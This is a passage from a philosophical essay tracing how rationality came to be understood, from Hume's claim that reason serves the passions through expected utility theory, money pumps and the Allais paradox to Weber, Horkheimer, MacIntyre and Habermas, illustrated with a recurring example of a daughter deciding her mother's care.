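Elsewhere Pascal does have feeling in mind. His friend M. de Roannez said that things pleased or shocked him at first and that he discovered the reason afterwards. Pascal thinks instead that his friend found those reasons only because the thing had shocked him. But he doesn't think people can simply trust their feelings either. Fancy resembles feeling so closely that people need a rule to tell the two apart. Reason might serve as the rule, but Pascal complains that it bends in every direction. He describes a permanent war within human beings between reason and the passions. Some try to renounce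 their passions and become gods, others try to renounce reason and become beasts, and both fail.

### Hume's argument

Hume thought there was no such war. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues roughly as follows.

1. Reason does two things. It compares ideas, as in mathematics, and it works out from experience what causes what.
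2. Comparing ideas moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts.
3. Knowing causes and effects moves nobody by itself either. If a man does not care about the cause or the effect, the connection between them will not interest him.
4. So reason alone never makes anyone act. Only a contrary impulse can hold a passion back, and reason has no impulse to give, so it cannot hold a passion back.
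5. A passion does not represent anything. Only something that represents can be true or false, so a passion cannot conflict with truth or reason.
6. People can therefore call a passion unreasonable only when a false judgement goes with it. The person may believe in something that does not exist, or may choose means that will not work. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and the passion is not.

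Hume ends the fourth step by saying that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and offers the rest as confirmation. He argues that reason cannot move people and that passions cannot be false. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

Hume illustrates this conclusion with a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, and who has no false beliefs about the world or the finger. Hume says that this preference is not contrary to reason. He does not call it reasonable either, since he thinks that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. He says the same of a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of a man who prefers what he himself admits is the lesser good to the greater. Hume finds this last case no stranger than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred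 pounds because of where it hangs.

### Do the premises hold?

Hume's list of what reason does will seem incomplete to someone who believes that her mother's dignity matters and that people can find this out by thinking. It also leaves out Aristotle's practical thought, which aims at truth in agreement with right desire. Hume takes the list for granted here, though he argues later in the *Treatise* that reason does not discover moral distinctions. Adding to the list would not alone refute him, because he could still ask how the extra truths move anyone to act.

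Everyday cases support Hume's claim that beliefs could not move people to act without a passion. Ruth and her brother can agree on every fact about falls and care homes, and only Ruth will ring the agency. But Hume's account of where desires come from makes the claim harder to defend. He says that people feel drawn to a thing, or averse to it, when they have a prospect of pleasure or pain from it. Having a prospect means expecting something, and people often form expectations by reasoning. If Ruth reads three reviews and concludes that a dull-looking novel will make her laugh, she may start to want it because of that conclusion.

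Hume can answer that she already liked laughing and used reason only to find out where she could laugh. He counts a general appetite for good among the passions, so he can always point to an earlier desire. But he would have to show that this desire exists in each case and is more than the fact that people tend to want what they expect to enjoy. Immanuel Kant later denied that reason always needs a desire to help it.

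The step from "reason cannot start an action" to "reason cannot stop one" depends on picturing the mind as a set of forces. Yet Hume himself describes a desire that stops without a contrary force. He longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and his longing ceases when somebody convinces him that it isn't. He would say that reason did not oppose passion here, since the desire went when the belief did. That is fair, but his theory then still allows much of what people ordinarily call controlling a passion by reason. For example, Ruth's anger at her brother still ends when she learns that the train never ran. Hume is too confident only about the timing. He says that passions yield the moment we see our mistake, but people can go on fearing a spider they know to be harmless.

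Later theorists of emotion deny Hume's premise that passions represent nothing. Hume likens his anger to his height, which isn't about anything. But when Ruth is angry with her brother for missing a visit, her anger is about him and what he did. A few paragraphs after the comparison with height, Hume himself writes that when another person injures him, he desires that person's "evil and punishment", which he could hardly do without having the person in mind.

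He could reply that the thought accompanying the anger is about the brother, while the anger itself is a bare feeling. But it is then hard to explain what makes this anger with her brother, rather than just anger she feels while thinking of him. If emotions do present their objects as being a certain way, they can be mistaken, and fear of a rabbit is mistaken in roughly the way a false belief is.

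Hume's premise that passions represent nothing is more plausible for simple desires than for emotions. A thirsty man wants a drink, but his thirst does not seem to represent anything as true, so it would be odd to call it false. Hume uses "passion" for both desires and emotions, so he may be right about desires and wrong about emotions. Even if he is wrong about both, his argument that reason cannot move people is unaffected, because it does not depend on this premise.

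### Calm passions

An obvious objection to the claim that reason never moves anyone is that people often seem to act on reason alone. For example, Ruth gets out of a warm bed to visit her mother, feels nothing in particular, and would say she went because it was the sensible thing to do.

Hume answers that some passions are calm. His examples are benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children, and the general appetite for good. These cause so little disturbance that people know them mostly by their effects. Reasoning also causes little disturbance, so people who judge by how things feel mistake a calm passion for reason. A person who keeps to her plans despite temptation has what Hume calls strength of mind, the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. He thinks nobody has it all the time.

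Hume is right that Ruth's calm does not prove reason was moving her, but it does not prove that a passion was moving her either. Someone who thinks she went because she judged that she ought to can also explain her calm that Sunday. Hume prefers his explanation because he has already concluded that reason cannot move anyone, so his appeal to calm passions defends that conclusion against a counterexample without adding support for it.

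The defence also makes the conclusion weaker than it first sounds. A passion that a person hardly feels and knows by its effects is little more than a tendency to act in a certain way. Hume comes close here to the theory that to want something is to be disposed to get it. If "passion" is used this broadly, it is easier to believe that a passion lies behind every action, but the claim is less informative about feeling.

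Like Hume, Plato thought that people have a quiet and steady desire for what is good. He placed it in the reasoning part of the soul, while Hume places it among these calm passions. That difference is partly about labels, but they also disagree about whether such a desire can be correct.

Hume uses neither Aquinas's conception of the will nor Hobbes's. In *Of liberty and necessity*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, he defines the will as only an impression that people feel and are conscious of when they knowingly do something. On that definition, the will no longer chooses between courses of action based on what the intellect understands.

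### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

Many scholars deny that Hume was an instrumentalist, though textbooks often present him as the founder of instrumentalism. Hume does say that reason has no other office than to serve the passions, and he counts choosing means that will not work as one of only two ways in which a passion can be unreasonable. But Mintoff (1998), in *Hume and instrumental reason*, calls the textbook view "philosophical folklore" and holds that Hume's arguments rule out every kind of practical reason, including instrumental reason.

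The dispute is about what goes wrong when a person chooses bad means. An instrumentalist thinks that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. On this view, someone who has decided to give up smoking, knows that he must stop buying cigarettes and buys them anyway is irrational. For Hume, however, a person who chooses insufficient means is unreasonable because he deceives himself about causes and effects. The smoker has no false belief about what buying cigarettes will lead to, so nothing in Hume's text makes him unreasonable.

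The verdicts are reversed for the woman who mixes her tonic with petrol, believing it to be gin. She is not at fault on Broome's view of rationality, but Hume would call her action unreasonable in his loose sense, because it rests on a false judgement about what is in the bottle.

Perhaps Hume did not see a need for a rule requiring people to take the means to their ends. He says that when people are drawn to something, the attraction spreads by itself to whatever they believe will bring it about. On this view, a smoker who wants to quit will feel some reluctance to buy cigarettes. If he buys them anyway, his craving was stronger, and Hume can say this without claiming that the smoker broke a requirement of reason. Hume observes that people often knowingly act against their own interest, and he does not call them irrational for it.

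This matters to modern instrumentalists because many of them refuse to criticise ends for Hume's reason, that a desire cannot be true or false. The smoker's failure to do what he knows he must do cannot be true or false either. If having no false belief protects the man with the scratched finger from criticism, it seems to protect the smoker too. An instrumentalist may answer that Hume defined reason too narrowly, and that it does more than detect falsehood. Mintoff considers that reply and argues that Hume's case can be rebuilt on assumptions that modern instrumentalists accept.

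The same reasoning would excuse the circle the logician found in Ruth's preferences. If preferences represent nothing, they cannot contradict one another as beliefs can. Hume does not discuss such a case, but he allows a man to prefer what he knows is the lesser good for himself, and it is hard to see how Hume could then object to a circle.

Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume writes that actions can be "laudable or blameable" but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. *A Brief History of Rationality*, a deliberately simplified history of these concepts, takes "reason" here to mean a faculty of the mind. On that reading, Hume means that we can never judge for or against an action using this faculty alone, and he leaves open whether any considerations count for or against what people want or do. The essay also credits him with widening reason in one respect, by making the judgment of probability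 its main work, where earlier philosophers had looked for certainty.

Hume transferred authority over conduct from reason to feeling. He thought that people tell virtue from vice by the approval or disapproval they feel when they consider someone's character, and he counted benevolence and love of children among the instincts of human nature. He could therefore condemn the man who would let the world be destroyed to save his finger as strongly as Plato would, but he would call the man cruel rather than unreasonable. If Ruth's friend told her that giving the house only 15 points was unfeeling, Hume would think the friend had made the right kind of criticism.

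## How did rationality become a set of consistency rules?

If Hume was right that preferences represent nothing, it is hard to say what is wrong with the circle in Ruth's preferences. By the 1950s many economists and statisticians agreed with Hume that no single preference can be irrational, but they considered a circle like hers clearly irrational. They came to this view through probability theory.

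### From good sense to consistency

At the end of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace called probability theory "only common sense reduced to calculus". He thought the theory made exact what people of good judgement already sense by a kind of instinct, often without being able to give a reason. He also claimed it leaves nothing arbitrary in the choice of opinions, so two sensible people with the same evidence should agree on how likely something is.

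Calculation lost much of its prestige during the nineteenth century. *Critique of Pure Mindlessness*, Heron's review of the historian Lorraine Daston's book on rules, traces the change to the division of labour. Adam Smith had described how workers could make thousands more pins a day if each performed only one or two of the eighteen operations. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines, applied the same idea to arithmetic. Labourers with little schooling could carry out a long computation once someone had broken it into additions and subtractions, and the least mathematical of them made the fewest mistakes. They had no discretion, whereas older rules had usually left room for it. The Rule of Saint Benedict, for example, allows each monk a cup of wine a day but lets the abbot give more in a hot summer. Babbage concluded that calculating takes little intelligence, which made it an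 unpromising model for reason.

In his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. Kant had made a similar suggestion, remarking that a man may be sure enough of his opinion to stake one ducat on it but not ten. Ramsey saw that a person's bets also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a man thinks that rain tomorrow is 70 per cent likely and that a dry day is 50 per cent likely. He will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. He has then spent $1.20 and will get back one dollar, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

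He can avoid this loss by putting rain at 70 per cent and a dry day at 30, or by putting rain at 2 per cent and a dry day at 98, even if the sky is black. Laplace had wanted the opinion that the evidence supports, but Ramsey's test requires only that a person's opinions be consistent with one another. Ramsey went further in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, and treated probability itself as a consistency condition on acting to get the best expected result. He still thought good thinking required more than consistency. The second half of his 1926 essay discusses what he called human logic, which would judge whether people's habits of forming beliefs are any good. Later decision theorists built mainly on the first half.

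### What the theorem proves

Ramsey had also sketched a way to measure desires by choices between gambles, but few economists noticed. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea independently in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists the axioms from which the theory now usually starts. In plain words they are:

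- *Completeness*: given any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that includes a chance of A to a gamble that offers the same chance of B and is otherwise identical.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.

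Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what decision theorists call a representation theorem. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms, it is possible to give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. For a gamble with two outcomes, the first of which has probability *p*, the formula is:

expected utility = *p* × (utility of the first outcome) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of the second outcome)

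The consultant's calculation for Ruth fits this formula. If her mother stays in her own house with visiting carers and avoids a serious fall, the outcome is worth 115 points to Ruth (100 for safety and 15 for the house). If her mother stays there and has a serious fall, it is worth 15. The expected utility of staying is therefore 0.7 × 115 + 0.3 × 15 = 85, compared with 90 for the care home.

The consultant had to ask Ruth for her figures, but von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to work them out from her preferences. Suppose Ruth could either have her mother safe in the care home for certain or gamble between the best outcome (safe in her own house) and the worst (a serious fall in the care home). She would gamble if the chance of the best outcome were 99 per cent, but not if it were 50 per cent. By continuity, she would be indifferent at some chance in between, say 87 per cent. If the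 worst outcome scores 0 and the best 115, then safety in the care home scores 0.87 × 115, or about 100. If Ruth had valued the house at 25 points, she would have been indifferent at 80 per cent.

On this account, saying that the care home has more expected utility for Ruth just means that she prefers it. The theorem does not show that she does any sums in her head, or that she ought to satisfy the axioms. *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia article, describes three steps in the argument: theorists lay down axioms, argue that rationality requires them, and then, in the only mathematical step, prove that anyone who satisfies them can be described as maximising expected utility.

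Leonard Savage, an American statistician, extended the method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken probabilities as given, but Savage derived both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Economists adopted expected utility as their theory of rational choice, and AI researchers later made it a design standard.

### Rules in place of judgement

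In 1952 Merrill Flood, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank with close ties to the US military, auctioned a babysitting job among his three teenage children. The job would go to whoever asked for the least money, but the children could make a deal among themselves first. After a week they had not agreed, and the job went for ninety cents, which Flood calculated was grossly irrational. He thought nations at war made the same kind of mistake.

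Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013), in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, use Flood's auction to introduce what they call Cold War rationality. They argue that between the Second World War and the early 1980s, American social scientists who disagreed about much else all assumed that rationality consists of rules, preferably ones that a machine could apply without judgement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted "a complete set of rules of behavior in all conceivable situations". The economist Jacob Marschak defined rational behaviour as following such rules in addition to those of logic and arithmetic.

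Some of these theorists claimed the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet as an ancestor. But when Condorcet wanted to know how small the risk of a false conviction should be in a just society, he looked for a danger anyone would accept without a second thought, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather, on a sound boat with a competent crew. He did the calculation but took the acceptable level of risk from ordinary good sense.

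The book arguably gives the Cold War too large a part. Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, von Neumann and Morgenstern published before the Cold War began, and the sociologist Max Weber had described the spread of calculation through business and government even earlier. Van Dongen (2014), in *The historical contingency of rationality*, an admiring review, notes that Erickson and colleagues themselves trace the ideal to industrial management in the 1920s and military research during the Second World War, and that it outlived the Cold War. He thinks they don't fully explain its rise. He attributes much of it to military funding, and suggests that politicians and generals also liked the hawkish conclusions that some of its best-known advocates reached. That could explain why the theory spread so widely, but people who found the axioms convincing may have had better reasons for accepting them.

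Erickson and colleagues also count consistency requirements among the algorithms, but following a consistency requirement, unlike following the procedure for long division, may not produce an answer. Ruth can follow the rule against circular preferences and still not know which of her three preferences to give up.

### The money pump

The usual argument that Ruth should give up one of these preferences is that somebody could exploit her. She prefers the care home to visiting carers, visiting carers to the spare room, and the spare room to the care home. Suppose she has settled on the spare room, and a broker charges a dollar for each change of plan, little enough that she will pay it to get any option she prefers. She pays a dollar to switch to visiting carers, another to switch to the care home, and a third to switch back to the spare room. She is then three dollars poorer with the same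 plan she started with, and the broker can repeat the trades.

Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing, because Ruth could avoid the loss by looking ahead. If she knows that the broker will make just these three offers, she can see that she would accept the last one and end up with C. So she should stop at B, having paid one dollar for something she prefers to C.

He therefore changes the order of the offers. Adapted to Ruth, the broker first asks for a dollar to go away and leave her with C. If she refuses, he will offer her A for nothing, and if she refuses that, he will offer her B for nothing. If she refuses everything, she keeps C without paying. Ruth again works backwards:

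1. At the last offer she would take B, since she prefers it to C.
2. So if she refuses A she will end up with B. She prefers A, so she would take A.
3. So if she refuses to pay the dollar she will end up with A. She prefers C to A, even at the cost of a dollar, so she pays.

She has paid for something she could have kept for nothing, even though she knew every offer in advance. Gustafsson argues that there are also problems with the reply that she should have resolved to refuse every offer and stuck to it. He finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that comes close to one for continuity.

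These arguments do not depend on what a person wants. A poisoner might want as many of his neighbours as possible to die and value each death at one point. He would prefer an even chance of killing ten people, worth 5 points on average, to the certainty of killing four, worth 4. He can rank any two plans, his ranking contains no circles, and he satisfies the other axioms. A broker could charge him once to switch from a plan that kills four to one that kills ten, but could not get him to pay to switch back. The man who would let the world be destroyed to save his finger from a scratch can be just as consistent.

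In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes two kinds of followers of Hume. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or preferring the means to a result one likes less when one is indifferent between the means themselves. Most users of expected utility theory who refuse to criticise ends are moderates. Broome argues that they cannot stay moderate, and the difficulty appears in choices where Savage once broke his own consistency rules.

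### The Allais choices

Over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two imaginary choices between gambles. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) examines what Savage did next. In the version Savage later published, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

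| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second between Gambles 3 and 4. Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did. They choose Gamble 1 because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 because its 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly worse than Gamble 3's 11 per cent and its prize is five times as large.

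No set of utilities allows both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, and $2,500,000 a utility of *x*. Gamble 1 has an expected utility of 1 and Gamble 2 has 0.1*x* + 0.89, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 must value the large prize at less than 1.1. Gamble 3 has an expected utility of 0.11 and Gamble 4 has 0.1*x*, so anyone who prefers Gamble 4 must value it at more than 1.1. The table shows why the two choices are inconsistent in Savage's view. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4, so they should not affect either choice. The other eleven tickets offer the same options in both choices.

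In a passage reprinted as *Allais's paradox*, Savage acknowledged that introspection about such cases seems to count against his theory. But after looking at the tickets in this way, he asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his second choice to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers.

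He decided which answer to change by consulting his own taste. The axiom alone could not settle this, since choosing Gambles 2 and 4 would also have been consistent. He thought about the tickets and the money, and a preference changed as a result. Dietrich and colleagues point out that this reasoning did not start from a premise about what rationality requires.

Some people go through the same exercise and don't change their minds. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues discuss, calls behaviour rational for a person if she would not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By that test, someone who understands Savage's table and still prefers Gambles 1 and 4 is not irrational. The same is true of a poisoner who would not wish to change his behaviour after seeing it analysed.

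### Which feelings change an outcome?

A person who keeps the Allais preferences may say that the table leaves out regret. If she takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1, she will get nothing, and she expects to bitterly regret passing up a certain half a million dollars. If she draws ticket 1 in Gamble 4, she will be disappointed, but she was probably going to get nothing anyway. So the two entries marked "nothing" describe different outcomes.

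With this change, her choices maximise expected utility. Suppose the large prize is worth 1.5 and getting nothing with bitter regret is worth −5. Gamble 2 scores 0.15 + 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.99, just below Gamble 1's score of 1. Gamble 4 scores 0.15, which beats Gamble 3's 0.11.

Broome objects that the same method can excuse anything. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that this is a circle, because staying at home is merely restful when he could have gone to Rome but cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. He therefore has four outcomes instead of three, and he ranks them without a circle. Ruth could likewise count the spare room as one outcome when the alternative was the care home and as another when it was visiting carers. If people may always split outcomes like this,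 the rule against circles forbids no pattern of choices.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between some of them. Under either rule, someone has to judge whether Maurice's reason justifies a preference. His fear of being a coward might, but few people would accept it if he said he minds staying at home only when the alternative begins with an M. But a Humean is not supposed to rule out any preference on its own. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean has to become extreme or stop being a Humean.

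A moderate Humean can reply by asking what Maurice really cares about, without asking whether he should care about it. If Maurice had never thought about cowardice until someone pointed out the circle, his excuse is false and he is inconsistent by his own standards. This seems right, so the axioms still have some force for people who describe their concerns honestly. But a man who really did care about the letter M would count as consistent. Broome's opponents can accept that, as they already accept the case of the poisoner, but it leaves them with little objection to a circle in someone's preferences except that the person has not thought of a reason for it.

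The money-pump argument has the same problem. Ruth could refuse to pay the broker's first dollar because she thinks having C and a dollar less is worse when she could have kept C for free. Gustafsson replies with a principle much like Broome's, that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks it does here. His defence of consistency therefore relies on a judgement about which differences matter.

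A person might take regret into account for two reasons. Regret may be painful, and then she can reasonably pay to avoid it, as she would pay to avoid a headache, whether or not it is justified. Or she may think she would deserve the regret, because passing up a certain fortune would have been foolish. This second reason depends on whether the regret would be justified. If Gamble 2 was a sensible risk, then drawing ticket 1 was bad luck and she made no mistake to regret. She has to decide how much each reason matters before she can begin the calculation.

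### Simon and the supply of ends

Herbert Simon, an American economist and cognitive scientist, was one of the best-known critics of the idea that people maximise expected utility. He argued that they have too little time, information and computing power to do so and must rely on simpler methods. But he agreed with the maximisers that reason does not choose our ends. In a passage from *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) that Smus quotes in his notes on the book, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental" and says that it "cannot tell us where to go", but at best how to get there. The same book also discusses how thinking and emotion interact.

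Formal theorists can reply to their critics that they never meant to supply ends. Nobody blames logicians when a valid argument has false premises, and the consultant told Ruth from the start that the 15 points had to come from her. This is a good answer to the complaint that expected utility theory fails to condemn the poisoner. But it does not justify Marschak's definition, which made following the rules the whole of rational behaviour, or Simon's claim that reason can do nothing about ends. Neither follows from the representation theorem, because if Plato was right that reason can discover what is worth wanting, a person who had discovered it could still satisfy all four axioms.

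## Is the story of a narrowing of reason true?

By the 1950s many economists defined rationality in a way that ignored whether a person's ends were worth pursuing. Several thinkers have treated such definitions as one symptom of a much larger change. They claim that people in the West once expected reason to show them how to live, and now expect it only to help them get what they want. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the most influential version of this story, and Max Horkheimer and Alasdair MacIntyre later gave their own.

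### Weber on values and calculation

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber sorts social action into four types. An action is *instrumentally rational* when someone calculates its likely consequences and uses them to reach ends he has thought about. It is *value-rational* when he consciously believes it is worth doing for its own sake, whatever comes of it. The other two types are action from emotion and action from tradition.

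Suppose Ruth refuses to force her mother to move into a care home. If she refuses because she expects her mother would be resentful and do badly there, her refusal is instrumentally rational. If she refuses because she thinks it wrong to force her, even if her mother will fall again at home, it is value-rational. Weber calls both rational, so he does not use the word as an instrumentalist would. But he requires only that people hold their values consciously and act on them, and a fanatic can do that just as well as Ruth can.

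Weber gives emotion a less favorable role. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, he advises sociologists to work out what investors would have done without emotion, and then to treat emotion as the cause of any difference from what they actually did. Jon Elster, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), objects that irrational influences can cancel each other out. For example, smokers and non-smokers both tend to overestimate the dangers of smoking. Smokers also play the dangers down to suit themselves, which leaves their beliefs more accurate than those of non-smokers but no more rational. So even when people act as they would have without emotion, a sociologist can't conclude that emotion played no part.

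The best-known part of Weber's story comes from *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919. Weber asks his audience to think about riding in a streetcar. Few passengers know how it works, whereas a hunter in a traditional society understands his own tools. But modern people believe that they could find out if they wanted to, because no mysterious forces are at work and one can "in principle, master all things by calculation". Weber calls this the disenchantment of the world, and thinks it has been going on for thousands of years.

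Weber also thinks that science cannot replace the guidance people once took from religion. Doctors can learn from medical science how to keep a patient alive, but not whether that patient's life is worth living. A teacher can tell a student what means her goal requires, what side effects to expect, and which ultimate convictions her position is consistent with. This includes the help Ruth got from the consultant and the logician. But no teacher can prove that the student should turn the other cheek, as the Sermon on the Mount recommends, or that she should resist evil. Weber compares such values to warring gods and says each person has to decide which to serve.

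Weber's examples show that values conflict and that science cannot settle the conflict, but not that one choice is never better than another. Ruth's concern for her mother's safety conflicts with her respect for her mother's wishes, but her friend may still be right about which matters more this winter. Weber gives little argument for his claim that the conflict between ultimate values is irreconcilable.

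Elster warns against confusing Weber's types of action with his account of rationalization, which is mainly about institutions. Weber thought modern businesses, courts and government offices had become more *formally rational*, meaning more calculable and predictable. If a clerk refuses Ruth's mother a grant because she scored one point too few on a form, the clerk is applying a general rule and need not be thinking about means and ends. Weber feared that people would become cogs in such a system, which he compared to an iron cage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber*, he also thought that predictable rules give people more freedom to pursue their own ends, and he denied that history follows any universal law. His account of offices and courts could be right even if philosophers had never changed their minds about reason.

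### Horkheimer's objective reason

Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of social theorists, wrote his version of the story in the United States after fleeing Nazi Germany. His *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) distinguishes two conceptions of reason. *Subjective reason* is the ability to classify, infer and calculate probabilities, and so to find means to ends that people take for granted. *Objective reason* belongs to the world as well as to minds. He says that Plato, Aristotle, the medieval schools and the German idealists all believed in a rational order that includes human beings and their aims, and thought a life was reasonable to the degree that it harmonised with this order.

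Horkheimer says that both conceptions of reason were there from the start and that reason never really directed society, so he is not describing a fall from a golden age. On his account, the power of thought that exposed myths as human inventions eventually exposed the objective order as one too, or seemed to. People still want justice and freedom, but saying that these are better in themselves than injustice and oppression has come to sound as empty as saying that red is more beautiful than blue.

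Horkheimer imagines powerful economic groups that find it useful to abolish majority rule and set up a dictatorship. Someone who can appeal only to subjective reason can warn them that the plan might fail or damage their own interests. But if the plan is likely to succeed, that person has no other objection, and by that standard the groups would be foolish not to go ahead. Horkheimer concludes that the statement that dictatorship is bad is then "rationally valid only for those who are not its beneficiaries".

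An instrumentalist can answer part of this. Some members of those groups may care about their fellow citizens, in which case a dictatorship would defeat their own ends. But Horkheimer is right that instrumentalists can't fault the reasoning of people who care only about power, or of the madman who wants a nuclear war. This is a reason to dislike instrumentalism, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Belief in an objective order doesn't protect democracy either, since Plato held such a belief and ranked democracy just above tyranny.

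Horkheimer notices that people now expect reason to work better once they have removed emotion from it. But he objects to subjective reason because it lacks a standard for judging ends, and he does not suggest that more feeling would supply one. Later in the book he also rejects a simple return to the old systems of objective reason, and wants subjective and objective reason to correct each other.

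His complaint is therefore separate from the case for tying reason to feeling. The Stoics believed in a rational order of the world but wanted to get rid of nearly all ordinary emotions, while Hume believed in no such order and gave feeling authority over conduct. Restoring objective ends might not change the role of emotion in reasoning, and restoring that role might not give people better grounds for objecting to a dictator.

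### MacIntyre's lost purpose

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposed a more specific cause in *After Virtue* (1981). He thinks that ethics in Aristotle's tradition described people as they happen to be and as they would be if they fulfilled their natural purpose, and gave rules for getting from the first condition to the second. A purpose lets people argue from facts to evaluations. A watch that loses an hour a day is a bad watch, because watches are for telling the time. If human beings have a purpose too, facts about how someone lives can show that they are living badly.

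According to MacIntyre, early modern thinkers stopped believing that human life has a purpose but kept the moral rules that went with it. They then had to justify the rules by appeal to untrained human nature, which the rules were supposed to change. They still thought people could reason about facts and mathematics, and so about means, but not about ends. MacIntyre finds this view in Pascal and Hume, among others, and sees its modern result in the business manager, who takes his goals as given and asks others to judge him on his efficiency.

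Unlike Horkheimer's, MacIntyre's remedy does involve feeling, because he wants to revive Aristotle's account of the virtues.

### Habermas's reply

Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that Weber and Horkheimer had mistaken one part of modern reason for the whole. People use reason to get results, but they also use it to reach an understanding with one another.

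Ruth could trick her mother into the care home by telling her that the boiler will take a fortnight to mend, or she could try to convince her to go. In trying to convince her, Ruth commits herself to the claims that the facts are as she describes them, that she has a right to ask this, and that she means what she says. Her mother can challenge any of these claims. She may reply that a new pill caused both falls and the doctor has stopped it, that daughters do not decide where their mothers live, or that Ruth only wants a quieter conscience. If either of them treats the conversation simply as a means to getting her own way, she is no longer trying to convince the other.

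Habermas thinks that this kind of reasoning became more common in modern life because people began to demand arguments for laws and customs that their ancestors had accepted on the authority of priests or tradition. He warns that markets and bureaucracies can displace it in places that depend on it, such as families and schools.

Habermas's theory answers Horkheimer's dictators if they try to justify themselves. They would have to offer reasons that the people they rule could accept in free discussion, and they probably have none. If they just send in the army, they make no claim that anyone can ask them to defend. Habermas can still call their rule unjustifiable, but it is harder for him to show that they are irrational not to care. He also applies his test mainly to rules that people have to share. He does not expect discussion to produce one answer for everybody on a different kind of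 question, such as whether Ruth's mother should value her kitchen above her safety. Even so, if he is right about shared rules, modern people can reason about more than means.

### Four stages, partly invented

The philosopher Karl Schafer tells a longer and more careful version of the history in *A Brief History of Rationality*. He sets it in an imaginary world called Atwater, whose history is tidier than ours, and divides it into four stages.

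1. Philosophers think of reason as a faculty of the mind with a function of its own. They disagree about how much it can discover, but use it to explain what makes a belief or an action rational.
2. As probability theory develops, they come to think that a person can be reasonable without being certain. Judging evidence well still takes judgement that no formula can replace.
3. Formal logic, decision theory and early computer science encourage people to define rationality by rules alone, without mentioning a faculty of reason or what is worth believing or doing.
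4. Some philosophers find this too thin to support serious criticism of anyone. They turn to *reasons*, meaning considerations that count in favour of a belief or an action, and criticise people for failing to respond to them.

Schafer says he does not know how much of this story is history and how much is myth. He worries that it may feel familiar to philosophers because it is part of the legend they like to tell about themselves.

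Schafer's stages suggest a different diagnosis from Horkheimer's. The second stage widened reason by admitting beliefs that fall short of proof. In the fourth, philosophers recovered much of what the third had dropped, under another name. Schafer sees an overall loosening of the ties between reason, rationality and reasons, which once got much of their meaning from one another. If so, "rational" has narrowed in meaning, but people may still criticise as much as before by using other words. Someone in the fourth stage can say that the poisoner has decisive reasons to stop without deciding whether he is irrational.

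### Philosophers who kept reason and feeling together

None of Schafer's stages is about emotion. If early modern philosophers in general had separated reason from feeling and desire, the separation should appear in the work of the major figures who wrote around the time of Hobbes and Hume, but four of them are hard to fit into the story.

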